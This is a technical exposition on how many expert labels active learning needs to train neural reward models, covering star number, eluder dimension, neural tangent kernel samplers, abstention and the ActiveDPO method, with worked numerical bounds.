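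2. A learner whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best function in the larger class is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best function in the smaller class.

The larger class therefore needs at least as many labels, and every worst-case lower bound for linear rules, including the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ bound from label noise, also applies to a network that can represent them. Upper bounds for linear rules don't carry over to the network, because an algorithm for linear rules is only guaranteed to approach the best linear rule, which may be much worse than the best network.

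The savings factor for a small class is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the factor for a larger class that contains it, because enlarging the class can raise the number of labels needed for both passive and active learning. At an error of 0.001, moving from cut-offs to intervals reduces the factor from about 100 to about 1, but enlarging a class in other ways may leave it unchanged.

With noise-free labels, Hanneke and Yang prove that active learning needs at least on the order of $d$ labels in the worst case. This is about 4,096 labels for linear rules over 4,096 features. For all the functions of a network with a VC dimension of 9 billion, it is about 9 billion, which would make training on 20,000 labels hopeless. But as Zhu and Nowak (2022) note in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, practitioners get fairly accurate networks from few labels. The functions that people want networks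 to learn must be much easier than the worst ones a network can represent. For oversight, the relevant lower bound is for the smallest class of judgements that a developer is sure contains the experts'. If that class is the linear rules over 4,096 features, the experts must give at least a few thousand labels. Passive learning needs about 410,000 at an error of 1%, so this bound allows active learning to use up to 100 times fewer labels.

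Large savings may also be possible where the disagreement coefficient is high. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, point out that only worst-case lower bounds justify the coefficient, so another algorithm may still do well on a particular problem where it is large. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same function class and distribution of examples. If any algorithm can get the error down to a constant multiple of the noise floor with $m^*$ labels, theirs does so with about $m^*\log|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of functions in the class. They also show that improving on the $\log|H|$ factor is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is likely to do it.

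For a large network, this factor removes the benefit. On a pool of a million pairs, a network that can fit every labelling has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ distinguishable functions. The factor is then on the order of a million, so the upper bound on label requests is at least the number of pairs. The theorem neither provides nor rules out a method that could train the reward model with 2,000 well-chosen labels.

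Hanneke's 2025 theorem, with its saving of order $1/\nu$, applies to neural networks. At a noise floor $\nu$ of 0.2 and an excess error of 0.01, with constants set to 1 and a VC dimension of 9 billion, the leading term falls from 18 trillion labels to 3.6 trillion. The fivefold saving is real, but both numbers are far too large to be useful to someone with 20,000 labels.

### The star number and the eluder dimension

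The star number is the size of the largest set of examples whose labels a class can switch one at a time from some starting function. If the starting function is the true one, labeling an example in this set eliminates exactly one alternative, so a learner may have to check every example in the set. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (2024) can describe the star number as the VC dimension of version spaces because choosing which examples to label can leave any subset of the alternatives in the version space.

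A set of examples that the class can label in every possible way always satisfies this definition, so the star number is at least the VC dimension. It can also be much larger. In two dimensions, place any number of points on a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of them from the rest, so linear classifiers have an infinite star number, and so does every network that contains them. For noise-free labels, Hanneke and Yang's worst-case bounds are then

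$$\max\{1/\varepsilon,\; d\} \;\lesssim\; \text{labels} \;\lesssim\; \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

An infinite star number adds only about $1/\varepsilon$ labels to the lower bound, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, or 100 labels at an error of 1%. The learner can ignore regions that hold less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, and at most $1/\varepsilon$ separate regions can hold more.

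The eluder dimension is a related measure that Russo and Van Roy introduced for problems in which a learner acts and learns at the same time. It concerns examples in a sequence, so each function has to agree with the truth only on the *earlier* examples. For cut-offs over $n$ scores, the eluder dimension is $n$, while the star number is 2. If the scores arrive in ascending order and the expert rejects each one, the next score could always be the first that she accepts. A learner that can choose the order avoids this by starting in the middle.

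Both measures also exist for functions with numerical values, such as rewards. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a version with a scale $\varepsilon$, which here means an error in the reward itself. The eluder dimension is the length $m$ of the longest sequence in which, for each $i$,

$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

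A function can match the true reward $f^*$ closely on every example seen so far and still be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on the next one. Strictly, the definition uses the longest such sequence at any scale of $\varepsilon$ or above. The definition of the star number replaces $j<i$ with $j\neq i$.

For linear functions of $p$ inputs with weights of total length at most $R$, the eluder dimension is only of the order of $p\log(R/\varepsilon)$. The lines that cut single points off a crowded circle do so by tiny margins, and the scale $\varepsilon$ ignores tiny margins. Adding a single ReLU unit changes this completely. For functions of the form $\max(0, \langle w, x\rangle + b)$, Li and colleagues show that both measures are at least

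$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{p/2}.$$

With $p = 20$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the eluder dimension is about 60, up to a constant, for the linear functions and at least 9.8 million for the single unit. Such a unit can output zero everywhere on the input sphere except on a small cap, and the number of non-overlapping caps grows exponentially with the input dimension. Labels on one cap give the learner no information about the others. Dong and colleagues proved this result independently.

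Some complicated classes behave differently. Li and colleagues also consider parities, functions that multiply together a hidden subset of $p$ inputs, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Representing them as linear rules takes at least $2^{p/2}$ features, yet their eluder dimension is at most $p$. A class is hard to query when its functions can be changed in one place without changing elsewhere, and ReLU networks allow this. In a reward model, the equivalent would be a fault that affects the scores of one narrow type of response and no others.

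### Assuming that experts' judgements are smooth

Zhu and Nowak obtained near-optimal guarantees for active learning with networks by restricting the judgements instead of the network. One earlier guarantee covered only noise-free examples spread evenly along a line. Another used a linear approximation of the network and, as its paper acknowledged, could be vacuous.

They describe each example by $p$ numbers between 0 and 1 and assume that $\eta(x)$, the probability that an expert gives $x$ the first label, changes smoothly with these numbers. More exactly, $\eta$ and its derivatives up to order $k$ are at most 1 in size. They also assume the low-noise condition with exponent $\alpha$, and that the learner knows $k$ and $\alpha$. (Their own notation uses $\alpha$ for smoothness and $\beta$ for the noise exponent.)

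The target error $\varepsilon$ determines the size of the network. By a known approximation theorem, a network with about $\kappa^{-p/k}$ weights can match any such $\eta$ to within $\kappa$ everywhere. A classifier based on this approximation can make a wrong choice only where $\eta$ lies within $\kappa$ of one half. By the low-noise condition, this happens on a fraction of about $\kappa^\alpha$ of examples, and each wrong choice adds at most $2\kappa$ to the expected error on that example. The excess error is therefore about $\kappa^{1+\alpha}$, and setting $\kappa = \varepsilon^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ reduces it to about $\varepsilon$. The network's VC dimension is then about $\varepsilon^{-p/(k(1+\alpha))}$, up to logarithmic factors.

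Their algorithm, NeuralCAL, runs a noise-tolerant form of CAL on this set of networks. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before, and updates the set of surviving networks only at the start of a round. The number of labels is about

$$\theta \cdot \varepsilon^{-\frac{p+2k}{k(1+\alpha)}} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \varepsilon^{-\frac{p+2k+k\alpha}{k(1+\alpha)}}$$

for passive learning, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient of the networks, taken at $\varepsilon^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Both rates, leaving out $\theta$, match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The table gives values for $\alpha = 1$ and an excess error of 0.01, with $\theta$ and all constants set to 1.

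| Input dimensions $p$ | Bounded derivatives $k$ | Active labels | Passive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10^3$ | $10^4$ |
| 10 | 2 | $10^7$ | $10^8$ |
| 100 | 2 | $10^{52}$ | $10^{53}$ |
| 100 | 100 | $10^3$ | $10^4$ |

The savings factor is 10 in every row because the two exponents always differ by $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The dimension affects how many labels each method needs, but not the ratio between them. The savings factor can therefore be correct even when both methods need more labels than anyone could collect. The last row looks feasible only because the judgements are extremely smooth, and the constants the table omits may grow with both $p$ and $k$.

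Even the factor of 10 depends on $\theta$. In the worst case $\theta$ is as large as $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, which is also 10 here, so active learning saves no labels. Zhu and Nowak show that $\theta$ stays bounded under special conditions, and that active learning is strictly better when there are only countably many possible examples. Written responses formally meet the countability condition, because each is a finite string of symbols. But the gain appears only once the errors under consideration are about as small as a single example's probability, and almost every long response has a negligible probability. Zhu and Nowak leave a full analysis of $\theta$ for networks to future work.

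A different assumption about the experts' judgements gives far smaller label counts. The Radon BV² space is a family of functions that contains networks with one layer of ReLU units. If $\eta$ lies in the unit ball of this space, the exponent becomes $(4p+6)/((1+\alpha)(p+3))$, which never exceeds $4/(1+\alpha)$ however large $p$ is. At $p = 100$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives about 8,700 labels, again with $\theta$ and the constants set to 1. The network has about 87 units with about 100 weights each, so a fairer count is nearer a million labels. Cheap annotators could still provide that many, but nobody could provide $10^{52}$. The noise and the number of inputs are the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the assumption about the judgements.

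### Letting the model decline

Even with smooth judgements, the number of labels grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Zhu and Nowak reduce this to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ by letting the classifier abstain on an example for a fixed penalty of $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.49, just below the 0.5 expected from a random guess. They compare the result with the best classifier that must always decide. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy had proved exponential savings for simpler classes, and Zhu and Nowak extend them to networks without needing a low-noise condition.

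On the earlier near-ties, where experts split 52.5 to 47.5, a learner that had to decide needed about 1,080 answers, and it would need more at a smaller target error $\varepsilon$. If declining counts as a loss of 0.45, it is better than even the right decision, which is wrong 47.5% of the time. The learner then only has to establish that the lean is small. Detecting the direction of a lean of 0.05 (a 55 to 45 split) takes about 270 answers, regardless of $\varepsilon$.

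The algorithm for this setting, NeuralCAL++, keeps a set of networks that estimate $\eta$. For each new example, it takes the range from the lowest to the highest estimate and widens it by a small margin. If the whole range lies within $\gamma$ of one half, the classifier declines to predict and the algorithm requests no label. It also requests no label if the range lies entirely on one side of one half, because the answer is already clear. It requests a label in all other cases.

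Zhu and Nowak suggest that this result explains why deep active learning works well in practice. It can't explain this numerically in high dimension, because the label count also contains a factor that can be as large as $\gamma^{-\mathrm{poly}(p)}$. They prove that some such factor is unavoidable, because even if $\eta$ is a single ReLU unit plus a constant, any active learner needs at least $\gamma^{-\Omega(p)}$ labels on some problem, with or without abstention. If the hidden constant in the exponent is one half, as in Li and colleagues' bound, then $\gamma = 0.1$ and $p = 20$ give $10^{10}$ labels. However, this lower bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ is sufficiently small, so it matters to a developer who has to rule out a single rare fault. If the difficulty lies in searching many separate places for one narrow feature, a developer content with 1% excess error can ignore most of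 those places.

In oversight, a declined case would go to a person, as in Zhu and Nowak's example of a medical imaging classifier that could leave the hard images to medical experts. The theorem assigns a fixed loss to each declined case, but an expert's time is limited, and label complexity counts only the labels used in training. Suppose the reward model declines 40% of pairs, the share of near-ties in the earlier example, and policy training requires a million comparisons. At twenty minutes each, the 400,000 declined pairs would take about 133,000 hours of expert time, compared with under 7,000 hours for the 20,000 training labels.

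The value of passing a declined pair to an expert depends on why the model declined. NeuralCAL++ declines when there is good evidence that the experts are split, so one more expert's answer is nearly a coin flip. A person adds much more when the pair is unlike anything in the training data, or when she can check something the model can't, such as whether a citation is accurate. The theorem excludes the latter case because it assumes that the networks can closely approximate the experts' judgements. For true near-ties, a developer could give both responses the same reward, which takes no expert time and doesn't push the policy towards either response.

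## Guarantees for neural networks through the neural tangent kernel

Bounds that count every function a large network can represent are too weak to help a developer with 20,000 labels. Gradient descent reaches only some of those functions, and theorists can describe which ones when the network is extremely wide. During training, such a network behaves like a linear model whose features depend only on its starting weights, so an algorithm can use confidence bounds for linear models to choose which labels to request. Awasthi, Dann and colleagues (2021) used this reduction in *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* to build what was, to their knowledge, the first computationally efficient active learning algorithm for deep networks with a guarantee.

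### Why a very wide network is almost linear

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, its output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by $\sqrt m$, and training moves each unit's weights by about $1/\sqrt m$. If the resulting changes in the contributions all have the same sign, they add up to about $\sqrt m$, so after the division the output changes by about 1. Each unit's curvature adds a correction on the order of the movement squared, $1/m$. Summed over $m$ units and divided by $\sqrt m$, these corrections come to about $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 units, the output can change by about 1 while the total correction is about 0.01.

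Training can therefore change the output substantially while each weight hardly moves, and the network stays close to its first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\text{change in output} \;\approx\; \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}(x;\theta_0)\,\cdot\,\big(\text{change in weight } j\big).$$

The derivatives in this sum make up the gradient, which shows how strongly the output $f$ reacts to each weight. The gradient depends only on the example and the starting weights, which don't change during training, so it can serve as a fixed feature vector $\phi(x)$, up to scaling. The inner product of two such vectors is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is large when a training step on one example also changes the prediction on the other.

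### The frozen selective sampler

Awasthi and colleagues consider a stream of $T$ examples, which here are pairs of responses. For each pair, a sampler predicts which response the expert prefers and immediately decides whether to ask her. The sampler is called frozen because it draws the network's weights at random once and never updates them. It represents the two possible predictions as two inputs, $(x,0)$ and $(0,x)$, so that a single function $h$ gives the probability that each prediction is right.

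1. **Score.** For both predictions, the algorithm estimates the probability of being right with a linear model fitted to the labels so far.
2. **Confidence width.** Let $Z$ be the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the labelled examples. The width is $\gamma\sqrt{\phi^\top Z^{-1}\phi}$, with $\gamma = \sqrt{\log\det Z + 2\log(1/\delta)} + S$. The number $S$ measures how complicated the experts' judgements are, and the user has to supply it. The algorithm adds the width to each estimate and predicts the label with the higher total.
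3. **Query.** It requests the label unless the estimate for its prediction exceeds one half by more than the width.
4. **Update.** After a query, it adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to $Z$ and refits the linear model, with a target of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Without a query, nothing changes.

For a feature vector of length 1 in a direction with no labels yet, the square root in step 2 equals 1. After $k$ labels in the same direction, it equals $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. If $S = 10$, then $\gamma$ is at least 10, so the width cannot fall below one half until the direction has about 400 labels. Until then, the sampler keeps requesting labels for such pairs even if the experts all agree.

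When the algorithm skips a pair, the whole confidence interval lies above one half, so the prediction matches the majority of experts. With high probability, this holds for all skipped pairs at once, so the errors all come from pairs whose labels the algorithm requested.

Let $H$ be the matrix of kernel values among all the examples and $\mathbf h$ the list of the true probabilities. The guarantee depends on two numbers:

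$$L_H = \log\det(I+H), \qquad S = \sqrt{\mathbf h^\top H^{-1}\mathbf h}.$$

The count of queries follows from splitting them at some distance $\tau$ from a coin flip. Under the low-noise condition with exponent $\alpha$, at most about $\tau^\alpha T$ pairs lie closer than $\tau$. Any other query requires a width of order $\tau$ or more. The squared widths of all queries add up to at most about $L_H(L_H+S^2)$, so there are at most $L_H(L_H+S^2)/\tau^2$ such queries. Choosing $\tau$ to balance the two groups gives the theorem's bound on the number of queries $N_T$, up to constants and small logarithmic terms:

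$$N_T \lesssim \big(L_H(L_H+S^2)\big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2}}\; T^{\frac{2}{\alpha+2}}.$$

The excess error is about $\big(L_H(L_H+S^2)/T\big)^{(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}$. It is measured against the best possible prediction for each pair, a stricter standard than the best function in a class. The bound has no misfit term because a wide enough network can reproduce the experts' probabilities exactly on the $T$ examples. If the judgements suit the network badly, $S$ is large instead.

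### What the kernel has to get right

Suppose two pairs of proofs are nearly identical. The kernel value is 1 between each pair and itself and 0.9 between the two pairs. (The algorithm's second copy of each pair doesn't matter here.) If experts prefer the first proof with probability 0.7 in both pairs, $S^2$ is about 0.5. Now suppose a sign error in the second pair makes its first proof wrong, so the probability is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Then $S^2$ is about 3.5, and it rises to 32 if the kernel value between the pairs is 0.99. $S^2$ can therefore be large when judgements depend on small details, which expert review is often meant to catch.

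$L_H$ measures how varied the examples are under the kernel and doesn't depend on the judgements. These two pairs contribute 1.16 to it, so a million pairs made up of 500,000 such couples, all unrelated to one another, would give an $L_H$ of about 580,000. The bound is informative only if $L_H(L_H+S^2)$ is smaller than $T$, so for a million pairs $L_H$ must be below 1,000 even if $S$ is negligible. Awasthi and colleagues note that $L_H$ grows only as $d_0\log T$ if the network has two layers and the gradient features lie in a space of $d_0$ dimensions. They also note that $S^2$ can grow in proportion to $T$, in which case all the bounds are vacuous.

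Between these extremes, the bounds weaken gradually. Suppose $L_H$ stays small, $\alpha = 1$ and the target excess error is 0.01, with constants set to 1. If $S^2$ is constant, the sampler needs a stream of 1,000 pairs and labels for 100 of them. If $S^2$ grows as $\sqrt T$, it needs a million pairs and labels for 100,000. In both cases, it leaves nine in ten pairs unlabeled.

### A million pairs

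The table applies the theorem to a stream of $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ pairs with $L_H = S^2 = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The combined term $L_H(L_H+S^2)$ is then 20,000.

| Low-noise exponent $\alpha$ | Queries | Reduction against labelling every pair | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 271,000 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 141,000 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| no near-ties at all | 20,000 | 50 | 0.02 |

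With no assumption about near-ties, the sampler may have to query the label of every example. At $\alpha = 1$ it still needs 271,000 labels, which would take about 90,000 hours of expert time at twenty minutes per label.

The reduction in the third column always equals $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess error in the last column. Zhu and Nowak's smoothness bounds give the same ratio when their disagreement coefficient stays bounded, and the complexity of the judgements again cancels out.

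These figures are not savings factors in the usual sense, because a passive learner might not need to label the whole stream. If the gradient features lie in a space of about 100 dimensions, the general passive rate for linear rules under the same noise condition gives the errors in the table with about 5,000 random labels. The sampler's bound is 54 times higher at $\alpha = 1$. It contains the product $L_H(L_H+S^2)$ where the passive rate has only the dimension, which alone makes it 200 times larger. At $\alpha = 1$, the sampler's bound drops below the passive rate only at an excess error below about 0.000025. The factor of 200 may be only an artifact of the proof, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee any saving over random labelling at the error levels a developer would aim for.

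The constants in the proof by Awasthi and colleagues raise the bound further. For $\alpha = 1$, it is about 2.1 million queries, which is more than the number of pairs. The stream must be about ten million pairs long before the bound requires fewer queries than labelling every pair.

### When nobody knows $S$

$S$ must be set before the sampler starts, but it depends on the experts' probabilities, which the sampler is meant to learn. If $S$ is set too small, the confidence widths are too narrow and it is no longer safe to skip pairs. Setting it too large makes the sampler request too many labels. Awasthi and colleagues deal with this by running many copies of the sampler, each with a different guess at $S$ and at the combined complexity term. The guesses double from one copy to the next. For each pair, they use the decision of one randomly drawn copy, and copies with low complexity guesses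 are more likely to be drawn.

Four tests remove copies whose guesses are wrong. Skipping a pair is safe when $S$ is large enough, so if two copies would both skip a pair but predict different labels, at least one has too small an $S$, and the first test drops the copy with the smaller value. The second drops a copy that makes many more mistakes than another on pairs where they disagree and only the dropped copy would have asked for a label. The third drops copies that request more labels than their guesses allow, and the fourth checks that the guess at the complexity term still covers the widths observed so far.

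The resulting guarantee is close to the one for a known $S$, but it is weaker and has more requirements. The third test needs a lower bound on the noise exponent $\alpha$ as an input, and developers rarely know one. The number of copies multiplies the bound. If $S^2$ grows as $T^\beta$, the error converges to zero only for $\beta$ below $1/(\alpha+1)$, whereas with a known $S$ any $\beta$ below 1 is enough. The proof also requires the complexity term to be smaller than about $T^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. In the worked example at $\alpha = 1$, this limit is 100 and the complexity term is 20,000, so the stream would need about $8\times10^{12}$ pairs to meet the requirement.

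### The width the proofs require

Everything so far assumes that the network is wide enough. For the frozen sampler, the proof requires a width at least on the order of $T^6$, multiplied by a power of the depth and by terms that grow when examples are nearly identical. For a stream of 20,000 pairs, $T^6$ is about $6\times10^{25}$, while the layers of large language models are thousands of units wide. With all other factors set to 1, a width of 4,096 is enough for a stream of four pairs.

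Awasthi and colleagues also analyse a version that trains the network. After each query, gradient descent refits all the weights to the labels so far, with a penalty for moving away from their initial values, and the algorithm computes its features from the current weights. The label bound has the same form, but the required width rises to the order of $T^{19}$, so two pairs need a width of over 500,000. At such widths the trained network provably stays close to the frozen one, so the theorem covers training only when it barely changes the network's features.

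These widths are sufficient for the proofs. Much narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, so a developer has to check by experiment.

### Replacing the kernel terms

In 2022, Ban, Zhang and colleagues removed $L_H$ from the bounds in *Improved Algorithms for Neural Active Learning*. Their algorithm, I-NeurAL, uses two networks. The first predicts the probability of each label, and the second uses the first network's gradient with respect to the input to predict the first network's error. The algorithm adds the two outputs and requests a label when the two best totals differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on its own prediction as if an expert had given it. It also continues training from the previous round's weights, whereas the trained sampler of Awasthi and colleagues restarts from the initial weights after every query.

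The threshold shrinks with the round $t$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log T/t}$. If every pair's label probability differs from $1/2$ by at least a fixed margin (the hard-margin case), the threshold eventually drops below that margin and queries stop, so Ban and colleagues claim that about $\log T$ queries suffice. Without a noise assumption, their theorem does not rule out querying all $T$ examples, and neither does Awasthi and colleagues' theorem at $\alpha = 0$.

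Their regret bound, which limits the total avoidable error over the stream, contains a new term $\mu$. This is the squared error of the best second network near the starting weights in predicting the first network's mistakes. If $\mu$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound is vacuous, as the earlier bound is when $S^2$ grows that fast. The width must still be polynomial in $T$. Ban and colleagues also improved the theory by measuring error on new examples from the same distribution, which is what matters for a reward model. They point out that the earlier regret measures error only on the examples in the stream.

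Both algorithms turn labelling into a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of several actions and observes its reward. Ban, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Active Learning Beyond Bandits*, warn that this approach may perform worse and need more computation as the number of classes grows. Preference labels have only two classes, so this problem hardly affects reward models.

In experiments, these methods make far fewer queries than the bounds allow. *Neural Active Learning Meets the Partial Monitoring Framework* (2024) tests an algorithm called Neural-CBP on streams of 10,000 examples. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it requested 1,305 labels on average. A version of I-NeurAL set to explore less requested 1,819 and still had higher regret. Neural-CBP's requests ranged from 190 on the shuttle dataset to 2,515 on the CIFAR10 images. These counts show how much of a stream the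 algorithm skipped, but they don't give a savings factor. Classifying digits is also much less ambiguous than choosing between two decent answers.

The guarantees of Zhu and Nowak avoid the linear approximation, and with it the enormous width, by assuming smooth judgements instead.

### Kernels as a way to pick examples

Several methods use the kernel only to decide which examples to send to experts, and then train the network in the ordinary way. Training the same network from different random initial weights gives different predictions, and in the infinite-width limit the kernel determines how much they vary at any input $x$. In *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees*, Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues (2023) approximate this variation with a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that takes less computation, and choose examples that make $\sigma^2(x)$ small across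 the test inputs.

With high probability, the error of an infinitely wide trained network at $x$ is provably at most a constant times $\sigma(x)$. The proof requires the true function to have a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which is close to assuming that $S$ stays bounded.

Because the variance doesn't depend on the labels, a developer can choose the whole set of questions before any expert answers and without training the network. This is convenient when experts work in one large batch, but the selection cannot adapt to their answers. To find a cut-off, a method that ignores the answers has to spread its questions evenly, so it loses the exponential speedup of binary search.

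Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Active Learning by Leveraging Training Dynamics*, choose the examples that would most increase the speed at which the training loss falls. The labels are still unknown at that point, so their method, dynamicAL, fills in the network's own predictions. The score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\|g_u\|^2 + 2\sum_{i} g_u^\top g_i,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on an example and the sum runs over the labelled examples. They prove that, for extremely wide networks, faster convergence goes with a lower bound on the error for new examples. The convergence result needs a width of the order of $n^7$ for $n$ training examples. In their experiments on three image collections, with ordinary convolutional networks, dynamicAL consistently did better than the other methods they tried.

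The second term in this score favours candidates whose gradients align with those of examples the network has already learned from. The confidence width in the frozen sampler has the opposite effect, because it shrinks in directions that already have labels. The conflict may be minor in practice, because the gradients of labelled examples are small after training to convergence. But two arguments from the same kernel lead to different selection rules, so the success of either rule is weak evidence that the kernel theory explains it.

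### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, apply the idea to preference labels for language models. They use direct preference optimisation, where the language model itself defines the reward. The reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the selection score is

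$$\big\|\nabla r(x,y_1) - \nabla r(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $V$ collects the gradient differences of the pairs chosen so far, in the role that $Z$ plays in the frozen sampler. A pair scores high if learning the expert's preference would move the weights in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The algorithm updates $V$ after each choice, so the pairs within one batch differ from each other as well.

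Their theorem applies to a sufficiently wide, fully connected network and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference for every pair is at most a multiple of the selection score, plus a remainder from linearizing the network. The remainder shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the network width, so making it ten times smaller requires a network about a million times wider. The theorem builds on a 2025 result for neural dueling bandits, which learn from comparisons between two options. It contains no label complexity bound and no comparison with random selection. It justifies treating high-scoring pairs as uncertain, but does not show how fast the error falls once experts label them.

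The implementation departs from the theorem in several ways. Lin and colleagues use pretrained transformers and compute gradients only for small add-on matrices (LoRA), which are 1 to 2% of the size of the full model. They compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, then scale it to length 1 to stop response length from influencing the choice. However, the paper describes longer responses as having smaller gradients in one place and larger gradients in another. The scaling also breaks the direct link to the theorem, where longer gradient differences mean larger possible errors. The gain from scaling was clear on one dataset and marginal on the other.

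Lin and colleagues compared selection methods on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. Each method chose 50 pairs for labelling, and the model trained on them. ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods. One of the earlier methods, which selects pairs by the difference in estimated reward, did worse than random selection on the Llama-2 model.

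A published reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied all the labels in these runs and also scored the final responses. Experts may judge by features that a neural network can't represent well, so labels from a network probably make the problem easier. Because the same network scored the responses, a method could also earn a higher reward by learning that network's mistakes. Lin and colleagues compared rewards at a fixed number of labels, which shows that selection helped but not by what factor it reduced the number of labels needed.

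The ActiveDPO paper predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly when the data are very noisy, and reports that the differences also tend to shrink for larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter model on the summarising task, ActiveDPO had no clear advantage by the last round. Expert oversight of a frontier model would involve both noisy labels and a very large model, so these experiments may overstate how much labelling ActiveDPO would save there.

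### Does fine-tuning stay close to the linear model?

The theorems assume random initial weights, but developers fine-tune pretrained models, often with few labels and small steps. Small steps make it plausible that the model stays near its linearization, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Lin and colleagues split the question into two parts. A 2020 proof shows that a transformer's kernel stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. There is no general proof that the trained transformer's predictions match those the kernel implies. They call this missing proof the main theoretical gap in their analysis, and cite a 2023 study of language-model fine-tuning by Malladi and colleagues as empirical support for the match. They judge their selection method by its results and do not measure how much the kernel changes in their own models.

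One of their experiments bears on the question indirectly. They fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on two different sets of example answers, then trained both versions on three different sets of preference pairs. One preference set gave the best win rate for the second version and the worst for the first. This could mean that fine-tuning on the example answers changed the model's gradient features, but it could equally mean that the two versions started with different mistakes, which would make different labels useful even with identical features.

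A developer could test the linear approximation on her reward model. She would fit a linear model to the network's gradients at the starting weights, using the same expert labels as for fine-tuning, and compare it with the fine-tuned network on held-out pairs. If their predictions nearly match, the kernel describes the network reasonably well and she can estimate $L_H$ for her data. If the fine-tuned network is much more accurate, training has changed its features.

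Such a change could reduce the number of labels the network needs. A network that learns to detect sign errors can separate the two nearly identical pairs of proofs, which a fixed kernel cannot do with $S^2$ below 32. But confidence widths computed from the gradients at initialization would then be based on features the network no longer uses. The sampler could therefore fail to send experts pairs that the network gets wrong.

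## Pretrained features and selection on the last layer

The kernel guarantees treat the gradients of the whole network at its starting weights as fixed features. A developer can fix the features more simply by freezing a pretrained network and learning only a linear function, called a head, on top of its last hidden layer. This last-layer reduction cuts the number of unknowns from billions to a few thousand, and statisticians have long known how to choose measurements for linear problems like this. The reduction works only if the experts' reward is close to a linear function of features the network already computes.

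### From billions of weights to a few thousand

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the $d$ numbers in the last hidden layer after the network has read prompt $x$ and response $y$. The reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, so the labels only have to determine the $d$ weights in $w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference label depends on the difference between two feature vectors:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top z), \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

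This is logistic regression on $z$ without a constant term. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), such a regression describes modern reward modelling better than the classical Bradley-Terry method, which estimates a separate score for every item.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where $d$ is 4,096. For linear rules over these features and 20,000 noise-free labels, the classical passive bound on the error rate is about 0.2, compared with 450,000 for a network with a VC dimension of 9 billion.

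The effective dimension can be smaller still, because the features of a network are usually correlated. Let $s_j$ be the variance of $z$ along its $j$-th principal direction, and suppose that training penalises the squared length of $w$ with strength $\rho$. After $n$ labels,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{n s_j}{n s_j + \rho}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if the labels outweigh the penalty there, and nearly 0 if they don't. If the variances fall as $1/j^2$, 10,000 labels with $\rho = 1$ give an effective dimension of about 154 out of 4,096. In the remaining directions, the penalty keeps the weights near zero. A distinction that appears in few pairs, such as whether a recommended drug dose is safe, may lie in one of those directions.

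### Two classical designs and their limit

Suppose first that each label is a numerical measurement of $w^\top z$ with noise of variance 1. A design assigns a share $\lambda_z$ of the $n$ labels to each pair $z$ in the pool. With $M = \sum_z \lambda_z zz^\top$, the variance of the predicted reward difference for a pair $z$ is $z^\top M^{-1}z/n$. Statisticians use two main criteria to choose the shares:

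- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for $w$.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top M^{-1}z$ in the pool, and so the variance of the worst-predicted pair.

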